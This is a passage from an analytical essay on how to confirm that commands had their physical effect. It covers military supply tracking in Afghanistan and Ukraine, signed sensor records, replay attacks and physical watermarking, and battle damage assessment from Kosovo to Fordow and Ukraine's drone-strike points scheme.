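| Radio tag | A reader detected this tag at this place and time | Where the tag is between readers, whether it is still on its container, and what the container holds |
| Satellite tracker | The tracker's own position | Whether it is still on the truck, and whether the truck has a load |
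| Electronic seal | Whether anyone has opened the door or broken the seal since a worker closed it | What was inside at the time, and the condition it is in now |
| Scanned document | Somebody scanned this document or barcode at this time | Whether the goods match the document |
| Recipient's signature | A person signed for the delivery | Whether that person counted anything, opened a box or had the authority to sign |

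An intact seal shows that nobody has opened a container since it was sealed, even if the container left the depot empty. Its reliability as evidence of the contents depends on the count made before the door closed. US transport rules rely on intact packaging in a similar way. Receivers of arms and ammunition must look for tampering and verify quantities. They need not open boxes during transport if nothing looks wrong, according to US Transportation Command specialists cited in DoD OIG's *Evaluation of Accountability Controls for Defense Items Transferred Via Air to Ukraine* (2023), a report by the Pentagon's inspector general. The number of items in an undamaged box therefore comes from its label or paperwork.

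Weighing the trucks would fill part of this gap. Two hundred shells at roughly 45 kilograms each weigh about nine tonnes. A weighbridge at each end would therefore detect a half-empty truck without anyone opening it, though it would not detect a load of the wrong shells.

### Tracking cargo to Afghanistan

US forces in Afghanistan had most of these instruments, but each worked only part of the time. The truck routes through Pakistan had 16 fixed radio-tag readers, but drivers could choose their own way to the border, so a truck might not pass a reader until it got there. In October 2010, a check at the Hairaton crossing on the Uzbek border found that thieves had taken the batteries out of 80 percent of the tags. Officials told GAO that about 40 percent of the tags on cargo for one base held wrong or incomplete data. These percentages come from one crossing and one base, so they don't describe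 the whole system.

Satellite trackers worked better, and the share of Afghan contractors' trucks using them rose from 10 percent in December 2009 to more than 90 percent in October 2010. Other contractors stood along the roads, reported passing trucks and telephoned the drivers. They also made drivers call from landlines, which gave some independent evidence of where a driver was.

Records of final delivery had large gaps. The Army's database had no delivery date for 42 percent of shipments of units' own equipment and 19 percent of resupply shipments due by land and sea between 2008 and 2010, more than 36,000 shipments in all. The Army's transport command believed that nearly all of them had arrived and that very few had been lost to theft or attack. It may well have been right, but it could not confirm this from the database.

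When bad weather or an attack made a delivery late, the command could release the carrier from its deadline, and many carriers thought they then no longer had to record the delivery. Their contract required them to get a signed receipt from the recipient, but the command did not always ask to see the receipt, and did not always update the database when it did.

One official said that about 7 percent of a brigade's containers sent through Pakistan arrived empty or nearly empty. The Pentagon calculated a theft rate of only 0.8 percent of cargo items, but it relied on loss reports that units had to file in an 11-step process. Officials from one unit said it had reported only 5 percent of its thefts because it had other work to do and a report might not bring the missing equipment back. The 7 percent and 0.8 percent figures are not directly comparable, because the first is a share of containers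 and the second a share of items, but the official rate was probably too low.

US Transportation Command measured its performance only as far as the 17 major logistics bases, but about 300 smaller bases and outposts lay beyond them. A shipment could meet the command's standard while the platoon that had ordered it was still waiting. Units that lost track of their cargo sometimes ordered it again, and one brigade reportedly reordered about 5 percent of its repair parts for this reason. Reordering can produce two deliveries, just as resending a command after a lost acknowledgement can cause it to be carried out twice.

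By 2018 the Pentagon had switched to "license plate" tags that carry only an identification number, according to the follow-up notes to GAO's *Warfighter Support* (2011). These tags are cheaper, and a stranger who scans one cannot learn what is in the container. But information about the contents now comes entirely from a database entry under that number, so reading the tag gives no separate evidence of what is inside. The military also combined many of its tracking systems into shared displays. It did not make training on loss reports mandatory, and GAO closed its recommendation to do so as not implemented.

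### Ukraine's delivery records

In Afghanistan, many shipments had no recorded delivery even though they had probably arrived. By contrast, officials recorded some deliveries of US arms for Ukraine before they happened. GAO's *Ukraine*, an audit published in March 2024, examined arms that the president gave from US military stocks. In October 2023, the official database of the Defense Security Cooperation Agency (DSCA), which manages such aid, listed 92 percent of these arms, by value, as delivered.

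The U.S. military services recorded arms for Ukraine as delivered at different points. The Army regularly did so when the arms began to move from its storage sites, potentially weeks before they reached Ukraine. The Navy did so when they arrived at a port outside the United States. The Marine Corps waited for an email confirming that Ukrainian officials had received them. The Air Force had no standard procedure as of June 2023. A field for the delivery date might have exposed these differences, but the database had none.

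DSCA officials told GAO that arms counted as delivered only when Ukrainian officials took possession, but the agency's written guidance did not define the point of delivery. The clerks were entering different events under the same word, but they were not breaking a clear rule. Programmers have used MAVLink's code 0 in much the same way.

GAO compared the database with a list of high-priority items that US European Command was tracking. For 71 of the 135 entries, the database showed full delivery while the command was still waiting for confirmation from Poland, where US staff handed over most of the arms. GAO then asked the staff in Poland for proof on 12 records where the two sources disagreed. The staff could confirm a transfer for four, but the quantities did not match the database for any of them. They could not tell whether the arms in the other eight records had arrived.

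These numbers do not give an error rate for the whole database. The list concentrated on items still outstanding, and GAO chose the 12 records because they were in dispute. The numbers also do not show that arms went missing. Leaders of the US headquarters that coordinated the aid said they reliably knew what had arrived, though they admitted weaknesses in the "audit trail". The danger was that the Pentagon might pay to replace weapons it had not yet handed over, or start monitoring from a wrong inventory.

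GAO recommended that the Pentagon define delivery and regularly check its data. DSCA's *Update to the Definition of Delivery for Presidential Drawdown Authority* (June 2024) provided the definition. Arms now count as delivered when ownership passes to the partner country, whose representative must sign a form accepting them, so a military service can no longer make arms count as delivered just by changing its own records.

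But ownership can pass before the arms arrive. DSCA calls this "constructive delivery" and allows it as soon as an item leaves its place of origin. The services must document physical delivery separately. The rule is clearer than before, but it defines a legal event. An agent that looked up a shipment in this database could receive the reply "delivered", with a genuine signed receipt, while the cargo was still in an American port.

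In foreign military sales, when a buyer claims that goods never arrived, the US government can answer with a document signed by the carrier that collected them, which counts as "constructive proof of delivery". DSCA's *Delivery Reporting Documentation for Case Closure* (2026) separately defines physical delivery as the partner's actual possession of the shipment at its final destination. Earlier wording used "physical (constructive) delivery" for handing goods to a carrier.

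The status notes to GAO's *Ukraine* (2024), with entries up to July 2026, list the definition as done but the recommendation for regular checks of the delivery data as still open. Two recommendations on tracking arms that the Pentagon buys from manufacturers for Ukraine are also open. Of the 118 such purchase cases that GAO examined in 2023, 56 had no delivery information.

### Three-way matching

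Three-way matching, which accountants use before they pay a supplier, also suits convoys. For a convoy, it means comparing the order, the depot's shipping document and the brigade's own count. The table applies this method to the 2,400 shells.

| Ordered | On the shipping document | Counted at the brigade | Which figures disagree | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 2,200 | 2,200 | Order and shipment | The depot sent too few |
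| 2,400 | 2,400 | 2,200 | Shipment and count | Shells disappeared on the way, or the depot loaded fewer than it recorded |
| 2,400 | 2,200 | 2,000 | All three | The depot sent 200 too few, and the brigade cannot find another 200 |
| 2,400 | 2,200 | 2,400 | Shipment and the other two | The shipping document is probably wrong, and the brigade has what it needs |

Comparing the order with the shipment reveals mistakes at the depot, and comparing the shipment with the count on arrival reveals losses on the road. Comparing the order with the count shows how many shells the brigade still lacks, but not where they went. The agent's signed receipt can help authenticate the order, but the shipment and arrival figures have to come from people or machines that handled the shells.

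The method depends on an independent count. If the soldier at the brigade copies 2,400 from the shipping document, the figures in the second row of the table will match even though 200 shells are missing. One remedy is to withhold the expected figure from the soldier until the soldier has reported the count. An agent that reads all three figures from one logistics database should also check that they were not copied from a single entry. The documents also need to name the shell type and the receiving unit, because otherwise 2,400 shells of the wrong calibre would match.

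Matching also fails when a document is missing. In November 2022, inspectors from the DoD OIG watched five shipments pass through the airfield at Jasionka in Poland. For three of them, US staff could not compare what they received with what the sender had shipped. One aircraft brought thousands of items, including small arms, night-vision devices and winter clothing, with a loading plan that did not identify them. The staff opened crates, but had no figure to compare with their count. Two shipments of howitzers also had incomplete manifests. This mattered less because howitzers are large and few, but in one of the shipments the staff could not check the accessories.

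Headquarters resolved most such cases by contacting the senders. At times it relied on Ukrainian personnel to help match the items after the handover, when US staff could no longer recount the cargo. The inspector general said the review had found no case of lost or excess items, according to the Washington Examiner's *‘Gaps in accountability’ found in US military aid to Ukraine*. However, a few missing rifles would have been hard to detect in a shipment without a manifest. GAO found that by May 2023, the Army unit in Poland was counting each shipment, comparing it with the manifest and clarifying differences before loading the trucks.

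### Friendly recipients and contested routes

A delivery is easier to confirm than most combat effects because the recipients want to help. A brigade that needs shells has every reason to complain if they do not arrive, whereas an enemy radar crew gains by hiding whether a strike worked. The depot and the brigade also have partly opposed interests, since each would prefer the other to be blamed for a shortage. Until the shells are fired, a second person can recount them if the first count is in doubt, but nobody can repeat an explosion to check the first observer's report.

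Much of this evidence is lost on a contested route. Drivers may have to switch off their trackers to avoid detection, and jamming can falsify the positions reported by any that stay on. Guards may abandon a checkpoint under fire. Trucks may split up, travel at night and unload in minutes, which leaves no time for a careful count. If a truck burns, the fire may destroy both its load and its papers.

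Officials far from the receiving unit can struggle to check a delivery even when it arrives. The United States ordered most of its officials out of Ukraine in February 2022. The embassy reopened that August with fewer people, and restrictions barred its staff from most areas outside Kyiv. They could not inspect weapons near the front, so Ukrainian officials reported on some sensitive items themselves. For less sensitive equipment, even the normal rules required officials to check only one item in the whole country each quarter, and according to GAO, a sighting on a local news broadcast could count.

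The only remaining evidence about the brigade's shells may be the brigade's own count, sent in a single message when it is safe to transmit. If that count is 200 below the depot's figure, headquarters may never learn whether the missing shells burned on the road, went to a neighbouring unit or were in use before anyone counted them.

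## What counts as an observation of the effect

A brigade's count of its shells is good evidence because a soldier looks at the shells themselves rather than a tracker or a shipping document, but it is weakened by the fact that the brigade may have reasons to report fewer shells than it received. The same questions come up for any effect-end instrument, meaning a sensor or observer that measures the effect itself rather than the command or the machine's own status, such as a camera, a radio receiver, a weighbridge or a person with a clipboard.

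### Five tests for an effect-end instrument

1. Does it measure the effect, or only something that usually accompanies the effect?
2. Does it report in time for the next decision?
3. Are its errors independent of the errors of whoever acted?
4. How hard would it be for an opponent to falsify?
5. Does its reading point to this command, or could something else have caused the change?

Suppose aircraft bomb a bridge to stop trucks from supplying an enemy division, and a photograph shows the middle span in the river. The bridge's condition is a proxy for the traffic. The trucks may already be crossing by ferry two kilometres downstream, and only a count of trucks on the far bank would reveal that. Often a proxy is all that is available, and a fallen span does make traffic less likely. The report should then list "span down" as the observation and "supply cut" as an inference.

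Whether an observation is timely depends on the decision it informs. In the radar example, the pilots of a group of aircraft must decide at 06:00, about twenty minutes after the drone's strike, whether to cross the radar's coverage. A satellite photograph taken at 09:00 is too late for that decision, however clear it is, but it will help whoever decides at noon whether to strike again. An observation can also come too early, since a picture taken a minute after an explosion may show only smoke.

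Shared errors are easy to overlook. Suppose a bomb steers by satellite navigation, and a second drone photographs the crater and labels the picture with a position from the same signals. If false signals have shifted both positions by 300 metres, the bomb lands in an empty field and the label puts the crater on the target. If a strike team and an observer each report one miss in ten as a hit, both will be wrong about one miss in 100 when their errors are independent, but about one in ten when the same false signal causes both errors, in which case the observer's report adds no information.

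An opponent can easily falsify some readings. After a near miss, the radar crew can switch off their transmitter, and a listening post that was recording the radar's pulses will pick up nothing, just as it would if the radar had been destroyed. The crew loses little by switching off for an hour, but a radar that is off for a week has stopped protecting anything, so a long silence is better evidence of destruction than a short one.

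The listening post may also record the radar's last pulse at 05:31, before the drone released its bomb at 05:38. In that case, something other than the bomb silenced the radar, perhaps artillery, a fault or the crew's decision to move. This may not matter to the pilots, who only need the radar to be off. But anyone assessing whether this bomb works against this radar would draw the wrong conclusion from the entry "radar silent after strike". Observing the radar shortly before the strike, as well as after it, narrows the possible causes.

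The table applies all five tests to four sources of evidence about the radar.

| Source | Measures the effect | In time for 06:00 | Independent errors | Hard to falsify | Tied to this strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drone's release report | No, only the release | Yes, if the link works | No | Depends on the security of the link | Tied to the release, but not to any damage |
| Video from a second drone | Visible damage only | Yes, if the link works | Only if it locates the target in some other way | A decoy can mislead it | Yes, if it films the impact |
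| A receiver listening for the radar | Whether the radar is transmitting | Yes | Yes | No, the crew can switch off | Only by the timing |
| The 09:00 satellite photograph | Visible damage only | No | Mostly | A decoy can mislead it | Only with an earlier photograph |

None of them measures whether the radar still works. An engineer could find out by inspecting it, but the enemy holds the site.

### The conditions in Toraman's draft

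Toraman describes what a signed record of a physical observation would have to contain. An identified witness states what it observed, using a named method, within a named time window, and against a criterion that somebody fixed before the action ran. The record refers to that criterion by its hash, so a later change to the wording would show. Applied to the radar strike, the conditions might look like this:

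| Condition | Example | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Identified witness | A reconnaissance unit that took no part in the strike | Nobody can judge whether the witness could see the target or had a reason to favour one answer |
| Named method | Video from a drone two kilometres away | A reader cannot tell an observation from a guess |
| Time window | 05:40 to 06:00 | Damage from a later attack counts as success |
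| Criterion fixed beforehand | The antenna no longer stands on its vehicle | The unit watches the video first and then decides what success means |

A fixed criterion can also be too narrow. If the crew abandon an undamaged radar, the strike fails the test in the table even though the commander got what he wanted. The witness should then report both facts rather than change the criterion, because changing it afterwards would remove the protection it gives.

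The record would also include the hash of the receipt that authorised the action and the hash of the execution grant, which is a permission for one particular attempt. These hashes identify the command that the witness's record is about, but they cannot show that the command caused what the witness saw. A record could therefore meet every condition in the draft and still attribute artillery damage to the drone.

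Toraman states that motor or controller telemetry alone "is not an observation of the object". For example, when the robot closed its gripper on empty air, its telemetry measured the gripper, not the cup. Some commands concern the machine itself. If a drone is ordered to climb to 500 metres, the drone is the object, and its altimeter measures the effect. Even when the object is separate, telemetry can be partial evidence. If the gripper's fingers stop seven centimetres apart, the width of the cup, the motor reading is some evidence that they are holding it, and a camera could confirm this.

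The draft covers independence separately. A user can ask for an outcome signed by an independent organisation. The verifying software must then determine itself how the two signers are related, because neither may declare its own independence. A receipt can never meet this request, since its issuer is the party whose account is in doubt. According to Toraman, none of the implementations the draft reports on can yet establish such independence. Even if they could, two separate organisations could still make the same error by relying on the same map or navigation signal.

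The draft also bars software from reporting "physical completion proven" without qualification. At most, the software may report that the evidence meets a stated policy, and it must name the trust settings behind that result. If a controller reports success and a witness reports that the effect did not occur, Toraman wants the result to show a conflict and keep both claims.

Toraman defines no format for such a record, so two developers could both follow the draft and produce records that neither developer's software could compare. Toraman's published companion document on outside evidence covers payments, which can be checked against a public ledger. Checking a payment is much easier than checking whether an enemy radar works, because the ledger entry is the payment and no public ledger records the radar's condition.

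*Agent Control Delivery Evidence* (2026), also posted with the IETF, separates the sending of an instruction, its observation by the receiver, the outcome of enforcing it and the observation of the resulting effect, but it too defines no receipt format. *A SCITT Profile for Physical-Site Engagement Receipts* (Wilder, 2026) does define a signed receipt for physical work at a particular site. In its "direct-witness" mode, the signing key stays inside protected hardware at the site. In its "delegated-witness" mode, the issuer signs with a key that can be elsewhere, and the site's hardware only issues the credential that permits this. Wilder acknowledges that the delegated mode gives a weaker guarantee, but claims that the receipt's vocabulary binds it to "what physically happened". That claim is too strong for either mode, because even a direct-witness signature can show only that the device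 signed the record, and whether the record is true still depends on what the device's sensors measured.

### Authentic data about a false scene

A camera can sign each picture as it takes it, together with the time and position, using a key stored in its hardware. This protects the data from the moment of capture, which is useful when a picture passes through several headquarters.

The signature cannot cover anything that happened before capture. Armies build decoys from wood, fabric or inflatable rubber, and may add a heat source or a simple transmitter so that the decoy also resembles the original to an infrared camera or a radio receiver. If a drone bombs an inflatable radar, its camera records an explosion at the right coordinates. The picture, the time and the signature are all authentic, but the real radar is still operating nearby. An opponent can also make an undamaged object look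 wrecked so that nobody attacks it again.

The same limit applies to simpler instruments. If somebody moves a thermometer into a refrigerator, its signed temperature reading is still accurate, but only for the air inside the refrigerator.

Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, used a different deception when it sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It recorded readings from normal operation and played them back to the monitoring system while it interfered with the machines. The operators therefore saw plausible readings that had once been true but did not describe the current state of the centrifuges.

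Signatures can help against this kind of replay, but an old reading keeps its valid signature, so the sensor must also sign the time or a fresh number that the monitoring system has just sent it. The signing must happen in the sensor, before the data reach any computer that the attacker controls. A sensor that the attacker has taken over will sign false readings too. None of these precautions helps against a decoy.

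Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues (2017), in *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems*, argue that a defender should authenticate a system's physical behaviour as well as its messages. They propose giving the system a "physical secret" that the attacker does not know and checking whether the measurements reflect it.

### Physical watermarking

One way to do this is physical watermarking, which Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli first proposed in 2009, though the name came later. The defender adds a small random signal to the commands and tests whether the measurements respond. An abstract of this work, in CITRIS's *TRUST Security Seminar*, compares a replay attack to intruders recording a security camera's video and playing it back during a break-in. A guard who suspected this could switch the corridor lights on and off at random. If the picture did not change, the guard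 would know it was a recording.

The basic formula, as given by Liu, Mo and Johansson, in *Active Detection against Replay Attack*, a survey of the method, is:

u_k = u*_k + Δu_k

Here k is the time step, u*_k is the command the controller would normally send, and Δu_k is the watermark. The software draws a new random value for the watermark at each step. These values average zero so that the watermark does not push the machine steadily in one direction.

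The test works as follows:

1. The software uses a mathematical model of the machine to predict each measurement, taking the watermark into account.
2. It subtracts the prediction from the actual measurement, squares the difference and divides it by the normal variance of such differences.
3. It adds up the results over the last T readings and raises an alarm if the sum exceeds a threshold.

With one sensor and no attack, the sum averages T. During a replay, the measurements contain the effect of an old watermark instead of the current one. Both the old watermark's presence and the current one's absence enlarge the prediction errors, so the average settles at T + 2sT, where s is the variance that the watermark adds to the predictions divided by the normal variance of the errors.

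For example, if s is 1 and the window covers ten readings, the average rises from 10 to 30. An alarm set at 20 would catch most replays and go off by mistake about 3 percent of the time. If s is only 0.1, the average rises from 10 to 12, too little to distinguish from chance. A window of 1,000 readings would make the difference clear, with averages of 1,000 and 1,200, but it takes 100 times as long to fill. A fainter watermark therefore takes longer to check, and the result may come too late for the decision that depends on it.

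Without a watermark, many systems cannot detect a replay. The recorded readings have the same statistics as real ones, so after a while the alarm goes off no more often than in normal operation. In some systems, however, the prediction errors grow during a replay and expose it.

The watermark makes control less accurate. Engineers often score a controller by adding up its deviations from the desired state and the effort used to correct them. For a machine with one input, the watermark raises this total from J to J + cq, where q is the variance of the watermark and c depends on the machine and the scoring. Doubling q doubles both the increase and s. A watermarked drone would fly a little less steadily and probably use more of its battery. Mo, Chabukswar and Sinopoli (2014) describe this tradeoff in *Detecting Integrity Attacks on SCADA Systems* as improving detection "by conceding control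 performance".

Later designs are meant to improve detection for the same loss. *Delay-Induced Watermarking for Detection of Replay Attacks in Linear Systems* (2024) derives the watermark from the system's own earlier states, with random delays. Another variant, covered in the survey by Liu, Mo and Johansson, leaves the commands unchanged and uses a filter to distort each sensor's output before transmission. A matching filter at the other end restores it. If the defender has changed the filter settings since the attacker made the recording, the restored readings are wrong. Control does not suffer as long as the filters stay synchronised, though detection is not guaranteed.

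Most of the evidence for watermarking comes from mathematics and simulation. In one simulation in the survey, the designers allowed the watermark to raise the control cost by 10 percent. The software first learned the behaviour of a randomly generated system over 10,000 steps. The attacker then recorded 100 readings and replayed them, and the detection score rose clearly. *Physical Watermarking for Replay Attack Detection in Continuous-time Systems* (2021) uses an example closer to military equipment, a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors). Liu, Mo and Johansson still list tests in real conditions as future work.

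The basic method also needs an accurate model, and the theory mostly assumes a linear system, in which twice the input produces twice the response. Software can learn the model during operation, but the version in the survey assumes that nobody attacks while it learns. An attacker who learns the model is a more serious problem, because they can observe the commands, including the watermark, calculate how the machine should respond, and send matching readings. The survey cites work by Rubio-Hernán and colleagues showing that the original schemes fail against such attackers.

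The watermark must also come from a computer that the attacker does not control. Stuxnet infected the industrial controllers, so a watermark generated and checked inside them would have offered little protection.

For a strike, the main limitation of watermarking is that it tests a system the defender can command. It can help show that readings from one's own drone are live, but nobody can add a small signal to the enemy's radar and watch the response. The nearest equivalent is to test the instrument, for example by turning a reconnaissance drone's camera by small random angles and checking that the picture shifts accordingly. This would expose a replayed video but not an inflatable radar, because a live picture of a decoy would shift the same way.

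## Strikes: how damage is observed, graded and misjudged

After a strike, armed forces estimate the physical and functional damage to the target, a process called battle damage assessment (BDA). They have to do this from outside, because an attacker cannot, for example, send a test signal to an enemy radar and watch the response. Analysts use pilots' reports, video, satellite photographs, intercepted radio traffic and whatever else they can get, and they grade each estimate by how sure they are of it.

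### Physical damage, functional damage and the target system

US analysts follow *Methodology for Combat Assessment* (CJCSI 3162.02A, 2021), an instruction from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Besides battle damage assessment (BDA), it covers collateral damage (harm to people and things that were not the target), how the munitions performed, and recommendations on whether to attack again.

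The chairman also issued a Notice 3162 in 2024. It could have changed details, but it does not seem to have replaced the method. The syllabus of the Joint Targeting School's *Combat Assessment (CA) Course* (2026) still includes the method "as outlined in CJCSI 3162", and a commercial standards catalogue lists the 2021 text as current.

BDA has three phases. The table applies them to the enemy radar from the earlier examples.

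| Phase | Question | Possible finding | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical damage | What did the attack break? | The antenna lies on the ground beside its vehicle | Video, and photographs from before and after the strike |
| Functional damage | Can the target still do its job, and how long would a repair take? | The radar cannot detect aircraft for at least a week | Receivers that listen for the radar, intercepted messages, knowledge of how the equipment works |
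| Target system | What did the attack do to the larger system that the target belongs to? | The air defence network has a gap, or a neighbouring radar covers it | Reports on the whole network, and the enemy's behaviour over several days |

Physical and functional damage can differ a great deal. A fragment that cuts a radar's power cable leaves a hole too small to see in a satellite image, but the radar stops working until someone replaces the cable. If a bomb flattens the crew's sleeping quarters, the damage is obvious in an image but may not interrupt the radar at all.

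Analysts give each finding a confidence grade. "Confirmed" means they are at least 95 percent sure, "probable" means 50 to 94 percent, and "possible" means less than 50 percent. The grade is separate from the amount of damage, so "light damage, confirmed" and "destroyed, possible" are both sensible entries. If someone copies only the word "destroyed" from the second entry into another database, its users can't tell that the analysts were less than 50 percent sure.

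Confidence usually falls from one phase to the next, because each finding depends partly on the one before. Suppose analysts are 95 percent sure that the antenna is down, and 90 percent sure that a radar in that condition stays off the air for a week. The chance that both are true is 0.95 × 0.9, or about 86 percent, so the analysts would call the physical damage confirmed but the functional damage only probable. If they are also 60 percent sure that no neighbouring radar can cover the gap, the chance that the network has an open gap is about 51 percent, which is the figure that matters most to pilots who want to fly through it.

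### Why an explosion may rate only "possible"

Under the US method, a detonation that a crew reports without imagery may rate only "possible", even if the crew saw the flash. This is because the grade is about the target, and the flash shows only that the explosive worked.

Suppose an aircraft drops bombs through cloud onto a target protected by jamming. In this invented example, 95 of every 100 bombs explode, but only 38 of those land close enough to damage the target. A crew that sees a glow under the cloud knows its bomb exploded, but the chance that it damaged the target is 38 in 95, or 40 percent, which is "possible". Without jamming, perhaps 85 of the 95 would land close enough, and an identical report from the crew would justify "probable".

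A later photograph can raise or lower the damage grade substantially. If it shows a crater in a field and an intact antenna 200 metres away, the crew's report of an explosion was still correct.

### Hit messages and weapon video

Some modern weapons exchange messages with aircraft during flight. A 2008 briefing by NAVAIR, the US Navy's aviation command, describes how this was to work for the JSOW-C-1 glide bomb. After a fighter releases the bomb, a second aircraft or another observer sends it updates on the target's position. The bomb sends back its own track, acknowledgements, and a message called "Bomb Hit Indication".

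The bomb has to send that message before impact because the impact destroys its radio, so the message reports a predicted hit. On a tactical radio network where each member transmits only in its own short time slots, the bomb must use its last slot before the predicted impact. If the bomb travels at 200 metres a second and that slot comes one second before impact, it sends the message from 200 metres away.

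This message is ambiguous in the same way as MAVLink's code 0, but its name is more misleading. After sending it, the bomb can still strike a tree, be shot down by an interceptor or fail to explode. The prediction is also wrong if jamming has corrupted the bomb's position estimate. The message still helps analysts decide when and where to look, and if a bomb stops transmitting halfway through its flight, something has probably gone wrong with it, unless only the radio link failed. But a tool that translated "Bomb Hit Indication" as "target hit" would overstate the message, because the bomb has no means of confirming a hit.

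Video from a weapon's own camera ends before the damage occurs, so another camera has to film the damage. When several weapons attack one target in succession, each weapon's camera can film the damage done by the one before it, so only the last weapon's damage requires a separate camera.

According to Military.com's *Bunker busters may say what they've smashed* (2003), the US Air Force's research laboratory planned to fit penetrating bombs with radio transmitters that would send data to nearby sensors as the bombs passed through soil and concrete. The laboratory expected to test one against a replica of an underground structure. The data would help analysts decide whether to attack again, because a bomb that slows sharply in concrete and then moves freely has probably entered a room. The data would not show what was in the room or what the explosion did to it.

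### NATO's tank claims in Kosovo

NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999 to force its army out of Kosovo. Its pilots mostly stayed above 15,000 feet, out of reach of many anti-aircraft weapons, and the Yugoslav army hid its vehicles and built decoys. When the bombing ended in June, the Pentagon said the attacks had destroyed about 120 tanks, 220 armoured personnel carriers, and 450 artillery pieces and mortars.

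NATO troops then entered Kosovo, which gave assessors a rare chance to inspect the targets in person. That September, General Wesley Clark, NATO's commander in Europe, presented a review of the pilots' claims. In May 2000, *Newsweek* published much lower numbers, which it said came from the US Air Force's own investigators on the ground.

| Type | Pentagon, June 1999 | Hits that pilots reported | Hits that NATO accepted, September 1999 | Wrecks on the ground, according to *Newsweek* |
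|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 120 | 181 | 93 | 14 |
| Armoured personnel carriers | 220 | 317 | 153 | 18 |
| Artillery and mortars | 450 | 857 | 389 | 20 |

NATO's review rejected about half of the pilots' reports. It accepted a hit if evidence such as cockpit video, before-and-after photographs or a witness supported it, even where the inspectors had found no wreck. The review listed only 26 wrecks of tanks and self-propelled guns.

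NATO and the Pentagon stood by the September figures after the *Newsweek* article appeared. They replied that a search for wrecks weeks after the attacks could find only what the Yugoslav army had left behind. The army had time and reason to remove damaged vehicles, either to repair them or to hide its losses. A Yugoslav general admitted to losing 13 tanks, which is close to the ground count, but he had reason to understate his losses.

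The reply is partly right. A count of wrecks gives a minimum, and an empty field does not prove that a pilot missed. But the reply also weakens the claim that the missing tanks were destroyed, because a tank that its owners can drag onto a transporter may fight again. "Hit" and "destroyed" are different grades of damage, so the 93 and the 14 partly measure different things. Neither figure supports the 120 destroyed tanks that the Pentagon announced in June.

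The ground count did not settle the argument even though the inspectors had access to the whole province. An inspection gives the strongest evidence when it takes place soon after the strike, before anyone has had the chance to clear up.

### Fordow and damage under a roof

A photograph of a bunker's roof shows where the bombs went in, but not how far they went, whether they exploded in a tunnel or in solid rock, or what the blast reached. If the roof is a thin layer of concrete, a collapse may be visible from above. The halls at Fordow lie roughly 80 to 90 metres inside a mountain, so the surface would look much the same whether the machines below were destroyed or undamaged.

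Satellite photographs taken after the June 2025 attack showed six fresh holes in the ridge, in two groups, from twelve bombs. This fits the plan to send several bombs down the same shaft, but it means that counting the holes would not give the number of bombs. The photographs were good evidence of accuracy, but everything about the inside had to be inferred. Within days, officials had made statements that seemed to contradict each other.

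| Date in 2025 | Who | Assessment | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 June | President Trump | The strikes "completely and totally obliterated" Iran's main enrichment sites | Physical damage |
| 24 June | An early report by the Defense Intelligence Agency, which leaked to the press | The strikes set the nuclear programme back by a few months | The target system |
| 25 June | John Ratcliffe, director of the CIA | The strikes destroyed several key facilities, which Iran would need years to rebuild | Physical and functional damage |
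| 26 June | Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | The centrifuges at Fordow no longer work | Functional damage |
| 2 July | The Pentagon's spokesman | The strikes set the programme back by one to two years | The target system |

Some of these statements conflict, since a few months and two years are different answers to the same question. The Defense Intelligence Agency had marked its early report as low confidence. Other statements are compatible. Iran could have lost every machine at Fordow and still have needed only months to resume enrichment elsewhere, if it had kept spare centrifuges and enough uranium.

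Grossi's argument is a good example of assessing functional damage without seeing the target. Centrifuges spin extremely fast and tolerate very little vibration, so he reasoned that bombs of that size exploding nearby had almost certainly broken them, whatever the state of the walls. The argument depends on physics and on where the bombs exploded, and it would fail if they had exploded much too high. It also covers only the centrifuges. Before the war Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, a short step from weapons grade, and vibration would not have made that uranium unusable.

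Nobody outside Iran could say for certain where that uranium was. Photographs from 19 June showed 16 trucks on the road by Fordow's tunnels. The trucks may have carried material away, or brought earth to block the entrances before the attack.

Iran suspended its cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025, and in November the agency reported that its inspectors had still not returned to the bombed enrichment sites or verified the uranium. The United States and Israel began a new war against Iran on 28 February 2026, and *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) describes Iran as still attacking US forces in late November. An inspection under those conditions is unlikely. If inspectors eventually get in, they will have to tell the damage of June 2025 apart from any later damage and work out what Iran repaired or removed in between.

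The bombs very probably hit their aim points, and the centrifuges at Fordow probably stopped working, but the effect on the whole programme was disputed from the start. "Obliterated" was at best a claim about the first of the assessment's three phases.

### Ukraine's points for strikes on video

Ukraine has built the largest known system for checking small strikes one at a time. Under a scheme that began in 2024, drone units upload video of their attacks, reviewers outside the unit examine it, and each accepted strike earns points. Units spend the points on drones and other equipment in an online military shop. This gives them an incentive to make false claims, which is a strong reason to have reviewers.

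The points for each target change with the army's priorities. In spring 2025, destroying a tank earned 40 points and damaging one earned 20. Killing a soldier earned 6, which the government later raised to 12. Because the score depends on whether a target was damaged or destroyed, reviewers apply a simple form of physical damage assessment thousands of times a week.

The pilot of an attack drone usually cannot supply the evidence alone, because the picture often breaks up before impact as the drone drops towards the ground and loses its signal. Units therefore try to keep a second drone overhead to film the explosion and the minutes after it. This second drone usually belongs to the unit that collects the points, so the footage is weak as independent evidence, although the reviewers are from outside the unit.

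President Zelensky said in January 2026 that drones had hit nearly 820,000 targets in 2025, with video of each. The total came without an error rate. If reviewers wrongly accepted only 2 percent of the videos, it would include about 16,000 false strikes, and the several known weaknesses of the scheme do not all show up as obvious mistakes:

- Soldiers told the BBC in 2025 of units that claimed each other's kills, or attacked vehicles that were already out of action to collect the points. Each video is genuine, and the second one adds no damage.
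- A soldier who lies still after an explosion may be dead, wounded or pretending. Ukrainian totals often combine the killed and the seriously wounded, which is more honest than a guess.
- A convincing decoy burns on video too.
- The scheme misses strikes in fog, strikes that nobody filmed, and damage that appears later. Artillery crews may get less credit than drone pilots partly because their work is harder to film.

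The duplicates are probably the easiest to remove, because two videos of one burning truck share a place and a time. A reviewer with the earlier video can see that the truck was already a wreck. This is the same precaution as photographing the radar shortly before a strike, and it depends on accurate labels from the units.

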